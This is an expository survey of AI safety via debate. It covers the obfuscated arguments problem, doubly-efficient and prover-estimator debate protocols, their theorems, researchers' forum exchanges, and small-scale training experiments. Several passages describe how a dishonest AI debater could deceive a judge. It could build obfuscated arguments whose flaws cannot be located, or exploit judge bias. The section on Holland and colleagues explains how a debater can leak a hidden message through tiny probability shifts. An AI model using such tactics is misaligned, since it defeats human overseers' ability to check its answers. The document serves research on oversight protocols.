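The physics examples show that people can write arguments whose flaws are hard for others to find, but not how often this works. Barnes and Christiano wrote that liars could do it "frequently", but gave no count of attempts, and all their published trees come from one field.

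They also had not systematically given the trees to other physics experts. This test matters because an argument counts as obfuscated only if neither debater can find the flaw. If another physicist found it in ten minutes, the first honest debater might have missed it. One author said they would welcome these experiments, but added that models might be better than people at building obfuscated arguments, so people's failure to build them would not rule the problem out.

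Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had written several of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could probably produce more. She said they had not "robustly experimentally shown" this, and she didn't think other people necessarily had to believe it. She was still pessimistic, and thought debate was significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random, and calls solving the obfuscated arguments problem an active area of research. In 2026, Li and colleagues still described the problem as a major obstacle for earlier debate theory, and proposed one of the protocols meant to overcome it.

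Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human trials, and take this as a sign that debaters may tend towards it in some settings. The trials show that people trying to win can discover the tactic. But the behavior of a few people who studied the game closely is weak evidence about what a model would learn in training, where it plays far more debates and whatever earns the highest reward is reinforced.

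### How much of it Irving and colleagues foresaw

Barnes and Christiano wrote that "Geoffrey and others", meaning Geoffrey Irving, had raised the underlying problem several years earlier, which was that optimal play on some questions takes more computing power than the debaters have, so debate might fail. Their post linked to a document about this, but commenters found that it was private. Barnes also told Filan that the issue was already in the original paper.

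The 2018 paper supports this only in part. It lists the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power among the gaps in its theory, expresses doubt that real systems could learn one way of debating random simulations, and raises the question of whether a debater could hide a flaw in an argument. But it does not combine these concerns into a strategy that a dishonest debater could use on many different questions.

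In 2019, Kovařík and Carey came closer to describing this problem. They discussed misleading arguments that sound plausible but take a long time to refute, so a dishonest debater can stall until the judge loses patience. An honest debater could refute these arguments given enough time, but wouldn't know what to refute in an obfuscated argument, however patient the judge was.

The new finding in 2020 was that people could apparently create this situation in ordinary language, for one physics question after another, with arguments that resembled honest ones. Alice doesn't need secret knowledge to do this. If Bob could see her internal calculations, as the 2018 paper had suggested, he could confirm that she doesn't believe her conclusion, but he still couldn't learn where her argument goes wrong, because she doesn't know either.

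## Doubly-efficient debate: honest debaters with limited computing power

The obfuscated arguments problem showed that an honest debater with limited computing power cannot always find the lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for debate protocols that would let such a debater always find it. They published their protocols in November 2023 and presented them at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024.

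Their protocols work for arguments that a person with enough time could check by reading every step. Barnes and Christiano reached roughly the same limit in 2020, when they concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what lies in MA. The 2023 paper works within this limit and shows how little of the argument a person needs to read.

The saving matters for tasks such as drafting a law. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* recalls Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who wrote laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, which the legislators who voted for them didn't notice. Without debate, expert lawyers would have to read all of a law written by a language model carefully before trusting it, and developers would have to pay for this again for every training example. In a debate, a second system with the same legal skill looks for such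 phrases, and a person judges only the one it points out.

### What changes from 2018

The 2018 theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. In the 2023 model, the honest debater must succeed using only polynomial time, even if the dishonest one uses any amount of computation. The dishonest debater therefore gains no advantage by secretly running a huge computation.

The new model also counts human judgements separately from the judge's other work, and it allows human answers to be random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that one can think of each answer as the opinion of a person picked at random. If 70% of people would call a study flawed, the oracle answers "yes" with probability 70%.

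"Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge work efficiently. The term comes from research on delegating computation, in which a customer pays an untrusted company to run a program and wants to check the result in much less time than running the program takes. That research uses a single prover, and its main methods fail when the program consults a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for single-prover methods that still work for such programs.

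After training, the debaters still debate, but without a human judge. Users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. In the 2018 proposal, developers could drop the debate after training and use the answer alone.

### Finding one wrong step

Suppose Alice claims that a program outputs "yes". The program can be a list of instructions in ordinary language, and some of its steps require a human judgement. It takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, and each question to a person is l bits long. O(T) means an amount that grows no faster than a fixed multiple of T, and O(1) means an amount that stays below a fixed limit.

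The simplest protocol is the halving game from 2018, which narrows the dispute to a single step. Because the program is now short enough to run, Alice can run it once and look up every state she needs. Bob reruns the disputed stretch each round, but its length halves each time, so he runs at most about 2T steps in total.

The judge has to read one memory state per round. For a program with a million steps and 10,000 bits of memory, the judge reads 20 states, or 200,000 bits. That is too much for a person, and a program that works through a large body of literature would need far more memory.

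Cross-examination removes this cost. In the formal definition, the debaters and the judge can question independent copies of each debater, and the judge can read selected parts of the debate and skip the rest. Developers can create a copy by running the same model again, or by deleting the earlier messages from the text it sees. The protocol then has three moves:

1. Alice writes out every step of the program, including her predictions of the human answers.
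2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks the step, with at most one question to a person. If the step is right, Alice wins. If it is wrong, Bob wins.

If the program outputs "yes", Alice can write down the true steps, and there is no error for Bob to point out. If it outputs "no", at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running the program himself. Finding it can't require more computing power than he has, because there are only T steps and he has time to check them all.

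How much reading the protocol saves the judge depends on how much text a person needs to judge one step. A clause in a contract may make sense only together with a definition 80 pages earlier, and Bob then has to point to both. If judging one clause required the whole contract, l would be as long as the contract and the protocol would save little reading.

### When people disagree

With random answers, Alice can no longer be right or wrong about a single answer. If 70% of people would say "yes", both answers are possible. Alice therefore states a probability, and the debaters draw the answer together. They repeat the following moves for each step of the program:

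1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is "yes", given the earlier entries it depends on.
2. Each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1.
3. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum is 1 or more.
4. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, they enter "yes". Otherwise they enter "no".
5. Bob accepts the step or stops the debate.

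If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts the disputed question to many people and compares the share who say "yes" with Alice's probability. Bob wins if the two are too far apart; otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never stops the debate, Alice wins if the last entry is "yes" and loses otherwise.

Neither debater can control the draw. If the numbers are 0.83 and 0.41, they add up to 1.24, and dropping the 1 gives a result of 0.24. Every result is equally likely as long as one number is truly random and the other doesn't depend on it. Asking separate copies ensures that neither side sees the other's number before choosing its own.

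### One study out of 600

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with the review of studies on caffeine and learning. Suppose the search finds 600 studies, and the instructions are to drop any with a clear methodological flaw.

Alice goes through the studies, quotes the relevant passages and predicts what percentage of people would see a clear flaw in each. For one study that found no benefit from caffeine, she says 75%. The draw gives 0.24, which is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed and is excluded. If she had said 20%, the study would have been kept with the same draw.

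Bob thinks only about 20% of people would see a flaw, so he stops the debate. The judge sends this one study to human raters. If 22 out of 100 see a flaw, Alice's estimate is far off and she loses. Nobody has to read the other 599 studies.

The researcher could also ask whether caffeine improves learning and leave the plan to Alice, who writes it, justifies each part and carries it out. The program that the debaters argue about then becomes "check that every part of the justification is clearly correct, then execute the plan". The theorems cover this version too, but they take the plan as given and don't count the time needed to find it, so they don't guarantee that a debater can come up with a good one.

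### How small errors add up

Alice could shift each of her 600 predictions slightly in the direction that suits her, instead of telling one big lie. Whether this matters depends on the program.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two questions about a population: what fraction of people say "yes", and whether the number who say "yes" is odd. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and an error raises each person's chance of saying "yes" from zero to 0.1%. The fraction rises by only 0.1 percentage points on average, but the chance of an odd number jumps from zero to about 43%.

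The Lipschitz condition excludes programs like the odd-or-even one. A program is K-Lipschitz if, whenever the probability of each human answer is off by at most some amount, the probability that the program outputs "yes" is off by less than K times that amount. K is about 1 for the average, because the program can pick a person at random and report that person's answer, but about 1,000 for the odd-or-even question.

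Literature reviews can fall anywhere between these two. An average effect across 600 studies is fairly stable, but a few studies may reverse a yes-or-no conclusion if the result only just passes a threshold for statistical significance.

### The theorems

The paper describes a protocol by the honest debater's time, the judge's time and how many questions the judge asks the oracle. The table gives all three for each theorem.

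| Human answers | Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Halving, with memory S | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Fixed | Cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Fixed | Cross-examination, Alice supplies the solution | O(T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Random | Cross-examination, K-Lipschitz program | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |
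| Random | As above, Alice supplies the solution | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

With fixed answers, the honest debater always wins. With random answers, the program has to output "yes" with probability above two thirds when the right answer is "yes", and below one third when it is "no". The protocol then has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, so the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, whatever the opponent does. The majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

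The proof gets 2/5 by adding four numbers. When the right answer is "no", the program itself still outputs "yes" up to 1/3 of the time. If Alice's probability is far off at any step, Bob almost certainly stops the debate and the judge almost certainly agrees with him. If it is only slightly off, Bob may let it pass, but by the Lipschitz condition all such small lies together add less than 1/150 to her chances of winning. The proof allows another 1/25 and 1/50 for unlucky samples.

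Every program with T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K that is at most a fixed multiple of T, so the theorem covers them all. But if K is close to T, the judge needs around T² questions, more than it would take to ask people about every step. The protocol saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. For a program with a million steps, K would have to be well below 1,000.

### Twenty million raters

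In complexity theory, a constant number of questions can still be very large. Even for K = 1, the protocol as printed allows a gap of only 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, between Alice's probability and the judge's sample. To measure a gap that small reliably, the judge draws about 20 million samples of human judgement for the one disputed step.

A more careful calculation could reduce the number, but estimating a percentage this precisely generally takes millions of answers. A hundred raters are enough for the caffeine study because the debaters disagree over whether the figure is 75% or 20%. The theorem has to cover much smaller lies, since Alice could repeat them at every step.

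The proof also places an equally strict requirement on honest debaters, whose predictions of human opinion must, for K = 1, be within about 0.08 percentage points of the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may not be able to predict this accurately, and ask whether a protocol could work with debaters who predict human opinion only approximately.

The theorem also assumes that whatever people would say is correct. If 75% of raters would see a flaw in a sound study because they misunderstand its method, an honest Alice has to say 75%, and Bob can't object. Letting the oracle answer randomly accounts for disagreement between people, but not for mistakes that most of them share. The paper leaves open whether debate could still work if the oracle were wrong about a limited set of questions.

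### The reservoir again

The protocol largely solves the 2018 problem with random simulations. In that problem, Alice could "show" that a reservoir would overflow by presenting 100 rainy days in a row, each plausible on its own.

In the new protocol, Alice says that rain has a probability of 50%, and the joint draw, not Alice, decides whether it rains. She now gets 100 rainy days in only about one in 10^30 debates. If she says 90% instead, Bob stops the debate, and the judge compares her number with real data. The oracle can represent measurements and other outside information as well as human opinion.

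This also means the debaters don't need to know the middle of a particular random run in advance, which Irving and colleagues thought real systems could not learn. The new protocol builds the run from beginning to end, and at each step the debaters only have to know what is likely to happen next.

In exchange, the debaters have to go through all T steps, while halving takes only about 20 rounds for a million steps. The solution therefore covers simulations that the debaters can run in full. The question must also have a clear answer, because the theorem guarantees nothing about who wins if, for example, the reservoir overflows in half of all runs.

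### A machine-checked proof

Google DeepMind has published a proof of the main theorem about random answers in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The package, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, covers the correctness of the protocol. It differs from the paper in some details, such as using different constants and taking random numbers from an outside source instead of from the debaters. The paper recommends trusting the Lean version's constants when in doubt.

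Irving (2023) announced the proof to other Lean users in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". He and his co-authors had written the proof mainly to learn Lean 4. A checked proof rules out mistakes in the derivation, but it can't show that people resemble the oracle in the model.

### Winning honestly and passing on a message

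The theorems cover who wins, but the judge may also learn other things from the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this gap in the protocol for random answers. In its example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is, and choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

In their formal version, Alice wants to pass on one bit of information, such as whether the maintenance was neglected. She works out each probability honestly, then adds a small amount for "yes" or subtracts it for "no". For K = 1, she can shift each probability by up to about 0.04 percentage points and an honest Bob will almost never stop the debate. Her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the program outputs "yes".

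The shifts are tiny, but they add up. Suppose the debate has 6.25 million steps, each with an honest probability of 50%. The expected number of "yes" entries is 3,125,000, give or take about 1,250 by chance. Shifting each probability by 0.04 percentage points changes the expected number by 2,500. Anyone who knows the honest probabilities can then read Alice's message with about 98% confidence.

Holland and colleagues prove that the information leaked grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shift, until the message is fully known. Their measure counts everything a reader could work out from the debate, even if the judge doesn't notice it.

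Stopping the debate can make the leak worse. An honest estimate from, say, 1,000 samples is always a multiple of 0.001. If Alice shifts it slightly, it no longer is, so a single reported number can reveal whether she moved it up or down. Reporting probabilities less precisely might help, but the paper leaves the effect on correctness for later work.

As a partial remedy, Bob could also complain about a consistent drift over many recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel out, while Alice's shifts all go in the same direction, so a longer window exposes smaller shifts. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when she is right.

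This is a lot of work for the judge, who has to sample every step in the window. For K = 1, the guarantee covers a shift of 0.04 percentage points only if the window has about 280 steps. With the protocol's constants, the judge would then need about 12 billion samples of human judgement. Alice could also use an even smaller shift in a longer debate.

The result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that trained debaters would behave this way. But debaters who use ordinary language have far more freedom than Alice has in the formal model, and they can use it without saying anything false. If the task is to find any one error in a document that contains several, Alice can answer correctly and also send the judge a message through her choice of error. Irving and colleagues had worried about debaters who manipulate the judge to win. Here Alice deserves to win, and Bob has no reason in the original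 game to object to the extra message.

### Steps that people can check

All these protocols require an argument divided into steps that a person can judge, and T is the number of those steps. An AI system might reach the answer in far fewer steps, but no person could follow them.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the theoretical reply that any argument an AI system finds should have a human version that is only polynomially longer. Human thought and AI systems both perform computations, and according to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine (a standard model of a computer) can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown.

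However, a polynomially longer argument can still be impossibly long. If n steps for the AI system became n^100 steps for a person, a ten-step argument would grow to 10^100 steps. The post also imagines a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data, where the human version of its argument would be about as long as the entire dataset. An honest debater could not write that down, so the theorem would be useless in practice.

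Obfuscated arguments defeat the obvious remedy of writing down the short argument and expanding only the step that Bob disputes. The post shows why by adding a second oracle for what the debaters know. Both oracles can return "I don't know", but the debaters' oracle can answer more questions than the human one. Alice can still write down confident answers where even the debaters' oracle has none, and Bob can't tell which of these answers is wrong without expanding every step.

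The post explores a way for Bob to expose this. In the example, Alice claimed to know that RSA-2048 had no prime factor in any of many ranges. Bob can multiply two large primes he chose himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range, which he already knows. If the copy cannot answer, Bob can make this question the subject of the debate, and Alice has to defend her claim that she can solve such problems.

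This works only if Bob can create questions to which he secretly knows the answer, and if Alice can't tell them from the real ones. He can't always create such questions. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string that looks random, and nobody knows how to work backwards from the string. Suppose the problem is to find an addition to a given random text that makes the string start with many zeros. Bob must search as long as anyone else. If he may instead choose the target string, he can pick an addition first, compute the string and ask Alice to find what produced it.

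A reader of the post asked why the copy couldn't say "I don't know" to Bob's question and still claim to know the answers in the original debate. One author replied that this would count against Alice only if the two problems were similarly hard, and that they didn't know how to state such an assumption usefully. The author added that they had a different protocol with better properties "coming soon".

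## Prover-estimator debate: probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out her whole argument. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursive debate, in which Alice explains only the part in dispute, but changed Bob's role. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, has to show where he is wrong.

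### The moves

The debaters start with a yes-or-no question and a fixed rule for combining subclaims. For example, a claim might count as true if all its subclaims are true, or if most of them are. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no. Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no at random with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
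2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one of these combinations at random, using Bob's probabilities, and applies the rule to it. If the result differs from his earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she earns the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
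5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. Once the current claim is simple enough, Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the judge decides whether the claim is true. Alice wins or loses the difference between Bob's probability and the verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If she says a probability is about right, neither of them gains or loses anything at that step. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so the judge's decision, which comes last, counts the most. As in cross-examination, the evidence for that decision comes from a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate.

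In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses which subclaim to debate next, because she claims to know where the probabilities are wrong. In earlier recursive protocols, Bob made that choice.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe a simpler version without random draws in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. In each round, the judge decides whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims fit the probability he gave before. This is closer to how a debate in ordinary language would work, but it gives the judge more to do.

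### Four claims, one of them false

The earlier argument that Paris is in Spain shows why obfuscation no longer works. Alice supports this conclusion with four claims about coins in sealed boxes. Both debaters know that exactly one is false but can't tell which without opening the boxes.

Suppose the debaters split the claim only once, and the judge then checks one of the four claims by opening the boxes. Up to 1 point is at stake in the opening draw, 4 in the comparison and 16 in the judge's check.

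| Stage | What happens | Alice's points |
|---|---|---|
| Opening draw | Bob says 0%, so the draw is "no", and Alice answered "yes" | 0 |
| Comparison | Alice says 0% is too low. Bob says that exactly one of the four claims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every possible draw makes the conclusion false, as he predicted. | 0 |
| Judge's check | Alice picks one claim, which Bob puts at 75%, and says this is too low | +4 if the claim is true, −12 if it is false |

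Alice wins 4 points three times out of four and loses 12 points the fourth time, so on average she earns nothing. Saying that 75% is too high also earns her nothing on average, because she would then win 12 points one time out of four and lose 4 points the other three times. In the older protocols, Bob would have had to guess which claim was false, and he would have guessed wrong three times out of four.

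With more claims, Bob's estimates are even closer to the truth. In the tree with 1,024 claims, his estimate for almost any claim Alice picks is off by a tenth of a percentage point.

Bob needs to give probabilities for combinations of claims. If he could only say that each of the four claims is 75% likely, and the protocol drew them independently, all four would be true about 32% of the time. That would contradict his 0% for the conclusion, and Alice would earn about 1.3 points for a lie. The human trials had a similar problem with counts of primes.

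The example works only because Alice doesn't know which claim is false. If she did, she could lie about Paris and then earn 12 points every time by picking the false claim in her own argument and saying that 75% is too high.

A commenter on the forum post asked about this case, in which Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, with the same heuristics. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or her context, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. He added that this fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model. The theory does not show how to make sure Bob knows whatever Alice knows.

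### What stops Bob from doubting everything

If low probabilities protect Bob against lies, he might try them against honest arguments too. Suppose four of six studies found a drug effective, and Alice truthfully says that more than half did. The stakes are again 1, 4 and 16 points.

If Bob is honest, he says 100%. Alice earns 1 point in the opening draw and nothing after that.

If Bob instead says 20%, Alice earns only 0.2 points on average in the opening draw, so he has saved 0.8 points. Alice then says that 20% is too low and lists the six studies. Bob has two main options:

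- He can tell the truth about the studies. The draw then shows that the drug worked in four of them, so the claim comes out true, and Alice earns 80% of 4 points, or 3.2.
- He can stay consistent with his 20%. To do this, he says there is an 80% chance that one of the four positive studies is not really positive, and that each of the four is equally likely to be the one. This puts each of them at 80%. Alice picks one and says 80% is too low. The judge confirms that the study is positive, and she earns 20% of 16 points, which is also 3.2.

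Either way, Alice ends up with 3.4 points on average instead of 1, so Bob loses by lying.

The stakes have to grow by at least a factor of four. If every stage were worth one point, staying consistent would save Bob 0.8 points at the start and lose him only 0.2 at the end. He could be 80 percentage points off about the claim while being only 20 off about any one study.

### Stable arguments

The factor of four in the drug example measures how stable the argument is. Suppose Bob's answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step of an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however Bob arranges his errors. A low ρ means small doubts about the subclaims can cause only small doubts about the conclusion. ρ equals a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which Li and colleagues used as the basis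 for their later protocol.

An argument can have many subclaims and still be stable. If 40 out of 60 studies support a drug, ten of the 40 have to be wrong before the majority disappears. If Bob picks ten of the 40 at random and claims they are wrong, each study has a one in four chance of being among the ten, so ρ is 4. If only 31 studies support the drug, a single error is enough to remove the majority, and ρ is 31.

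Arguments in which every step has to be right are the worst case. If a conclusion depends on all of 60 steps, Bob can say that exactly one is wrong and that he doesn't know which. Each step then has only a 1/60 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly false, so ρ is 60. He gives the same answer to an obfuscated argument. It protects him from a liar, but it also lets him cast doubt on a correct proof with little penalty.

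Brown-Cohen and colleagues use software to explain what a stable argument might look like. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often guess where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. Alice would have to provide enough tests that the code is probably correct even if Bob doubts each one.

They also hope that each relevant claim depends either on precise reasoning, as mathematical proofs do, or on noisy evidence, as most empirical science does. Debaters could then prove the mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. It is unclear how to handle arguments that closely mix the two. An economic forecast, for example, may rest on both noisy data and a chain of assumptions that all have to hold.

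The forum post describes one way to make an argument stable, an idea that goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Alice supports each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and accepts the majority answer. If each of 11 pieces of evidence is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000.

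Voting can require a lot of evidence, because the construction repeats the vote at every level of the argument. With 11 votes at each of three levels, every basic claim needs 11 × 11 × 11, or 1,331, independent pieces of evidence. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If all 11 sources copied the same press release, the vote would add nothing. Without voting, stability is needed only to let an honest Alice win, but if developers use voting to achieve stability, safety also depends on the evidence being independent.

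### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose a debate has d levels of splitting and the judge's final check is worth 1 point. The completeness theorem guarantees that an honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. In the examples above, ρ was 4 and d was 1, so this minimum is 1/16 of a point.

This guarantee requires that every step of Alice's argument be ρ-stable and that she be able to answer the question and every subclaim that could come up. The second condition rules out questions she can answer only by a method she can't break down into subclaims she can also answer. For example, she can't support her answer about RSA-2048 with claims about which range contains a factor. If each condition fails on at most 1% of questions, the guarantee holds on at least 98%.

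Irving explained in the comments why the second condition matters. Without it, one could rewrite almost any question in algebraic form so that it has plenty of independent evidence, which would make the argument stable. But Alice would have no practical way to work out the answers to the new subclaims.

The soundness theorem covers a dishonest Alice and needs neither condition. For every strategy she might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computing power. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly as often as she can. She gets almost nothing if she always lies, and at most about 90% of what an honest Alice could get if she is right on 90% of questions.

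Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two results to prove that Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at equilibrium. With ε at 1%, this is more than 95%. The required conditions can fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, which is a much smaller fraction than the 5% Alice may get wrong. For ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, it is one question in 25,600. In practice, researchers would have trouble even measuring whether unstable arguments are that rare.

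### Building Bob from Alice

The soundness proof uses Alice's abilities against her to show that Bob can give good enough probabilities without solving subclaims that may be impossibly hard.

We start with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. We then look for a test that uses Alice to distinguish the true answers from answers drawn at random using Bob's probabilities. For example, she might be able to tell that claims about old library code are false more often than Bob says. If such a test exists, we use it to adjust Bob's probabilities and look for another. A standard result about gradient descent limits how many adjustments we can make before no such test remains. At that point, Alice can do no better on average than guessing in which direction Bob is wrong.

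The finished Bob is this list of adjustments. He must consult Alice for each one, but he never has to find the flaw in her argument.

Nobody can build Bob this way in practice, because each adjustment requires a comparison with the true answers, which may take exponential computing power to find. The proof shows that a small enough Bob exists, but training would have to find him by some other method.

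"Small enough" can still be very large. The limit on Bob's size grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step, because he has to give a probability for every combination. For six subclaims, this factor is 262,144. For 60 studies, it is about 10^54, so Alice couldn't list all 60 in one step.

The margin η also increases the computation required, because Bob's size grows with 1/η² and η has to be smaller than Alice's honest reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). In a deep debate, his size therefore grows roughly like ρ^(2d), while the full tree of subclaims has q^d leaves. By this bound, the protocol takes less computation than checking the whole tree only if ρ is smaller than the square root of q. With ρ = 4, each step needs at least 17 subclaims, and the factor 2^(3q) is then already about 2 × 10^15. These are upper bounds from a proof, and a trained model might need far less,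 but the theorem doesn't show that the protocol would be practical.

Prover-estimator debate does help with another obstacle to training. If Bob picks subclaims at random in a tree with three levels and 60 branches at each step, he finds a single flaw on average only once in 216,000 debates, so training would hardly ever reward him. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows with ρ^d, which is 64 for ρ = 4 and d = 3.

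### Right on average, against a known opponent

The soundness guarantee holds only on average over many questions. In the debate about Paris, Alice earns nothing on average by lying, but she still gets a positive reward three times out of four. The result of a single debate is therefore weak evidence of who was honest. This may be acceptable in training, where only the average reward matters in the long run, but it is a serious limitation for anyone using one debate to decide whether a particular bridge is safe.

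The average also depends on which questions Alice gets. Bob's probabilities might be reliable for the mix of questions in training but badly wrong for a rare type. If Alice later faces mostly questions of that type, the theorem no longer limits how much she can gain by lying.

The theorem is also restricted because Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. It describes a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader. Suppose Bob has learned that she tends to hide flaws in arithmetic. If she starts hiding them in citations instead, his probabilities may no longer work, and he has to adapt before training rewards her for the change.

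Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob several times for every update to Alice. They also suggest giving the debaters different roles. In most experiments with language models, the debaters differ only in who speaks first. To get Bob's probabilities, researchers could ask a model the same question many times or read off how likely it is to answer "true".

The later protocol by Li and colleagues removes both restrictions.

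### Barnes on the title

Barnes wrote in a 2025 comment on the forum post that she was "really impressed" by the technical work, and she considered it a big accomplishment to formalize the problem in a way that allowed meaningful proofs. But she didn't think it should change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive debate, and she called the paper's title "a bit misleading".

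Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, asked Barnes why she didn't see the new protocol as a bigger change. Barnes answered that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated gives soundness, but the hard part is doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that look similar. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post with Christiano.

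The protocol's conditions support her point. If Alice gives an honest proof that depends on every step being right, she can earn only a tiny reward for showing that Bob's doubts are wrong. In this case the protocol discourages lying but doesn't give the honest side a practical way to win.

Barnes saw two ways debate might still overcome the problem. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, because they are hard to construct for most questions or because honest debaters can usually find a short and stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her trials might have done better if they had used more independent lines of evidence. Or someone might find a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would have noticed a flaw if there had been one. For example, they probably would have noticed a flaw in the proof of the primality test, but not in the claims about factors.

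Irving agreed, and hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to expose obfuscated arguments, since he thought later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted studies in which well-trained judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than studies that show a small but statistically significant improvement over a baseline.

Pfau proposed a dataset for testing how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook proof, which the judge can't see, and argue about whether it uses a certain theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about what makes a proof natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence about naturalness would look like.

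Barnes had expected the title to change in the next version. The July 2026 revision added three authors but kept the title. It also corrects an error in the main theorem. The first version defined stability using Bob's conditional probability for each subclaim, given the answers to the earlier ones. The new definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

The revision also changes which arguments qualify. Barnes had pointed out that the first definition excluded any argument in which errors add up, including proofs. In one example from the post, if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the conclusion with about 95%. The new definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each step, so it no longer automatically excludes proofs. But a high ρ makes the honest reward so small that debating a proof may take as much work as checking all of it.

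Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if the judge has a systematic bias, such as always finding claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks the one to debate, so she can choose where the bias helps her. If Bob predicts the judge's biased answers, his probabilities may contradict each other, but if he keeps them consistent, the judge may rule against him. Irving called human bias a big issue and noted that it could make the result unsafe even if someone checked every branch of the argument, so a better rule for choosing branches would not be enough.

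### Training small models to play

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first attempt to train language models in this game. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Alice had to defend the claim that a certain answer was correct and break that claim down into simpler ones about the passage.

Both debaters started as the same model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and then trained separately. Guan and Hou later repeated the experiment with models of three and eight billion parameters. Larger commercial models, including GPT-5 mini, replaced the human judge. They checked each final subclaim several times and used the majority answer.

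Training ran for up to 100 iterations. In every iteration, Bob learned to bring his probabilities closer to the larger models' answers. Alice learned only in every fifth iteration, through reinforcement learning that rewarded her for finding Bob's errors and for breaking claims down in ways that led to correct answers. This schedule follows the advice to train Bob more often than Alice, but it gave Alice at most 20 updates.

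Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the quality of his probabilities varied widely from one iteration to the next. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behavior hardly changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou say a version of Alice who never learned anything would probably have performed about the same.

With the larger models, Bob's errors still fluctuated and Alice's reward stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to run 120 iterations. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's first subclaim did not properly represent the original claim, and her next one had little to do with the first. Bob gave every subclaim a probability close to 50%, even though he could read the passage.

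Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents converged to strategies that exploit Bob's weaknesses or to uninformative equilibria. Their measurements fit a simpler explanation, that training barely changed Alice and so can't have taught her to exploit Bob.

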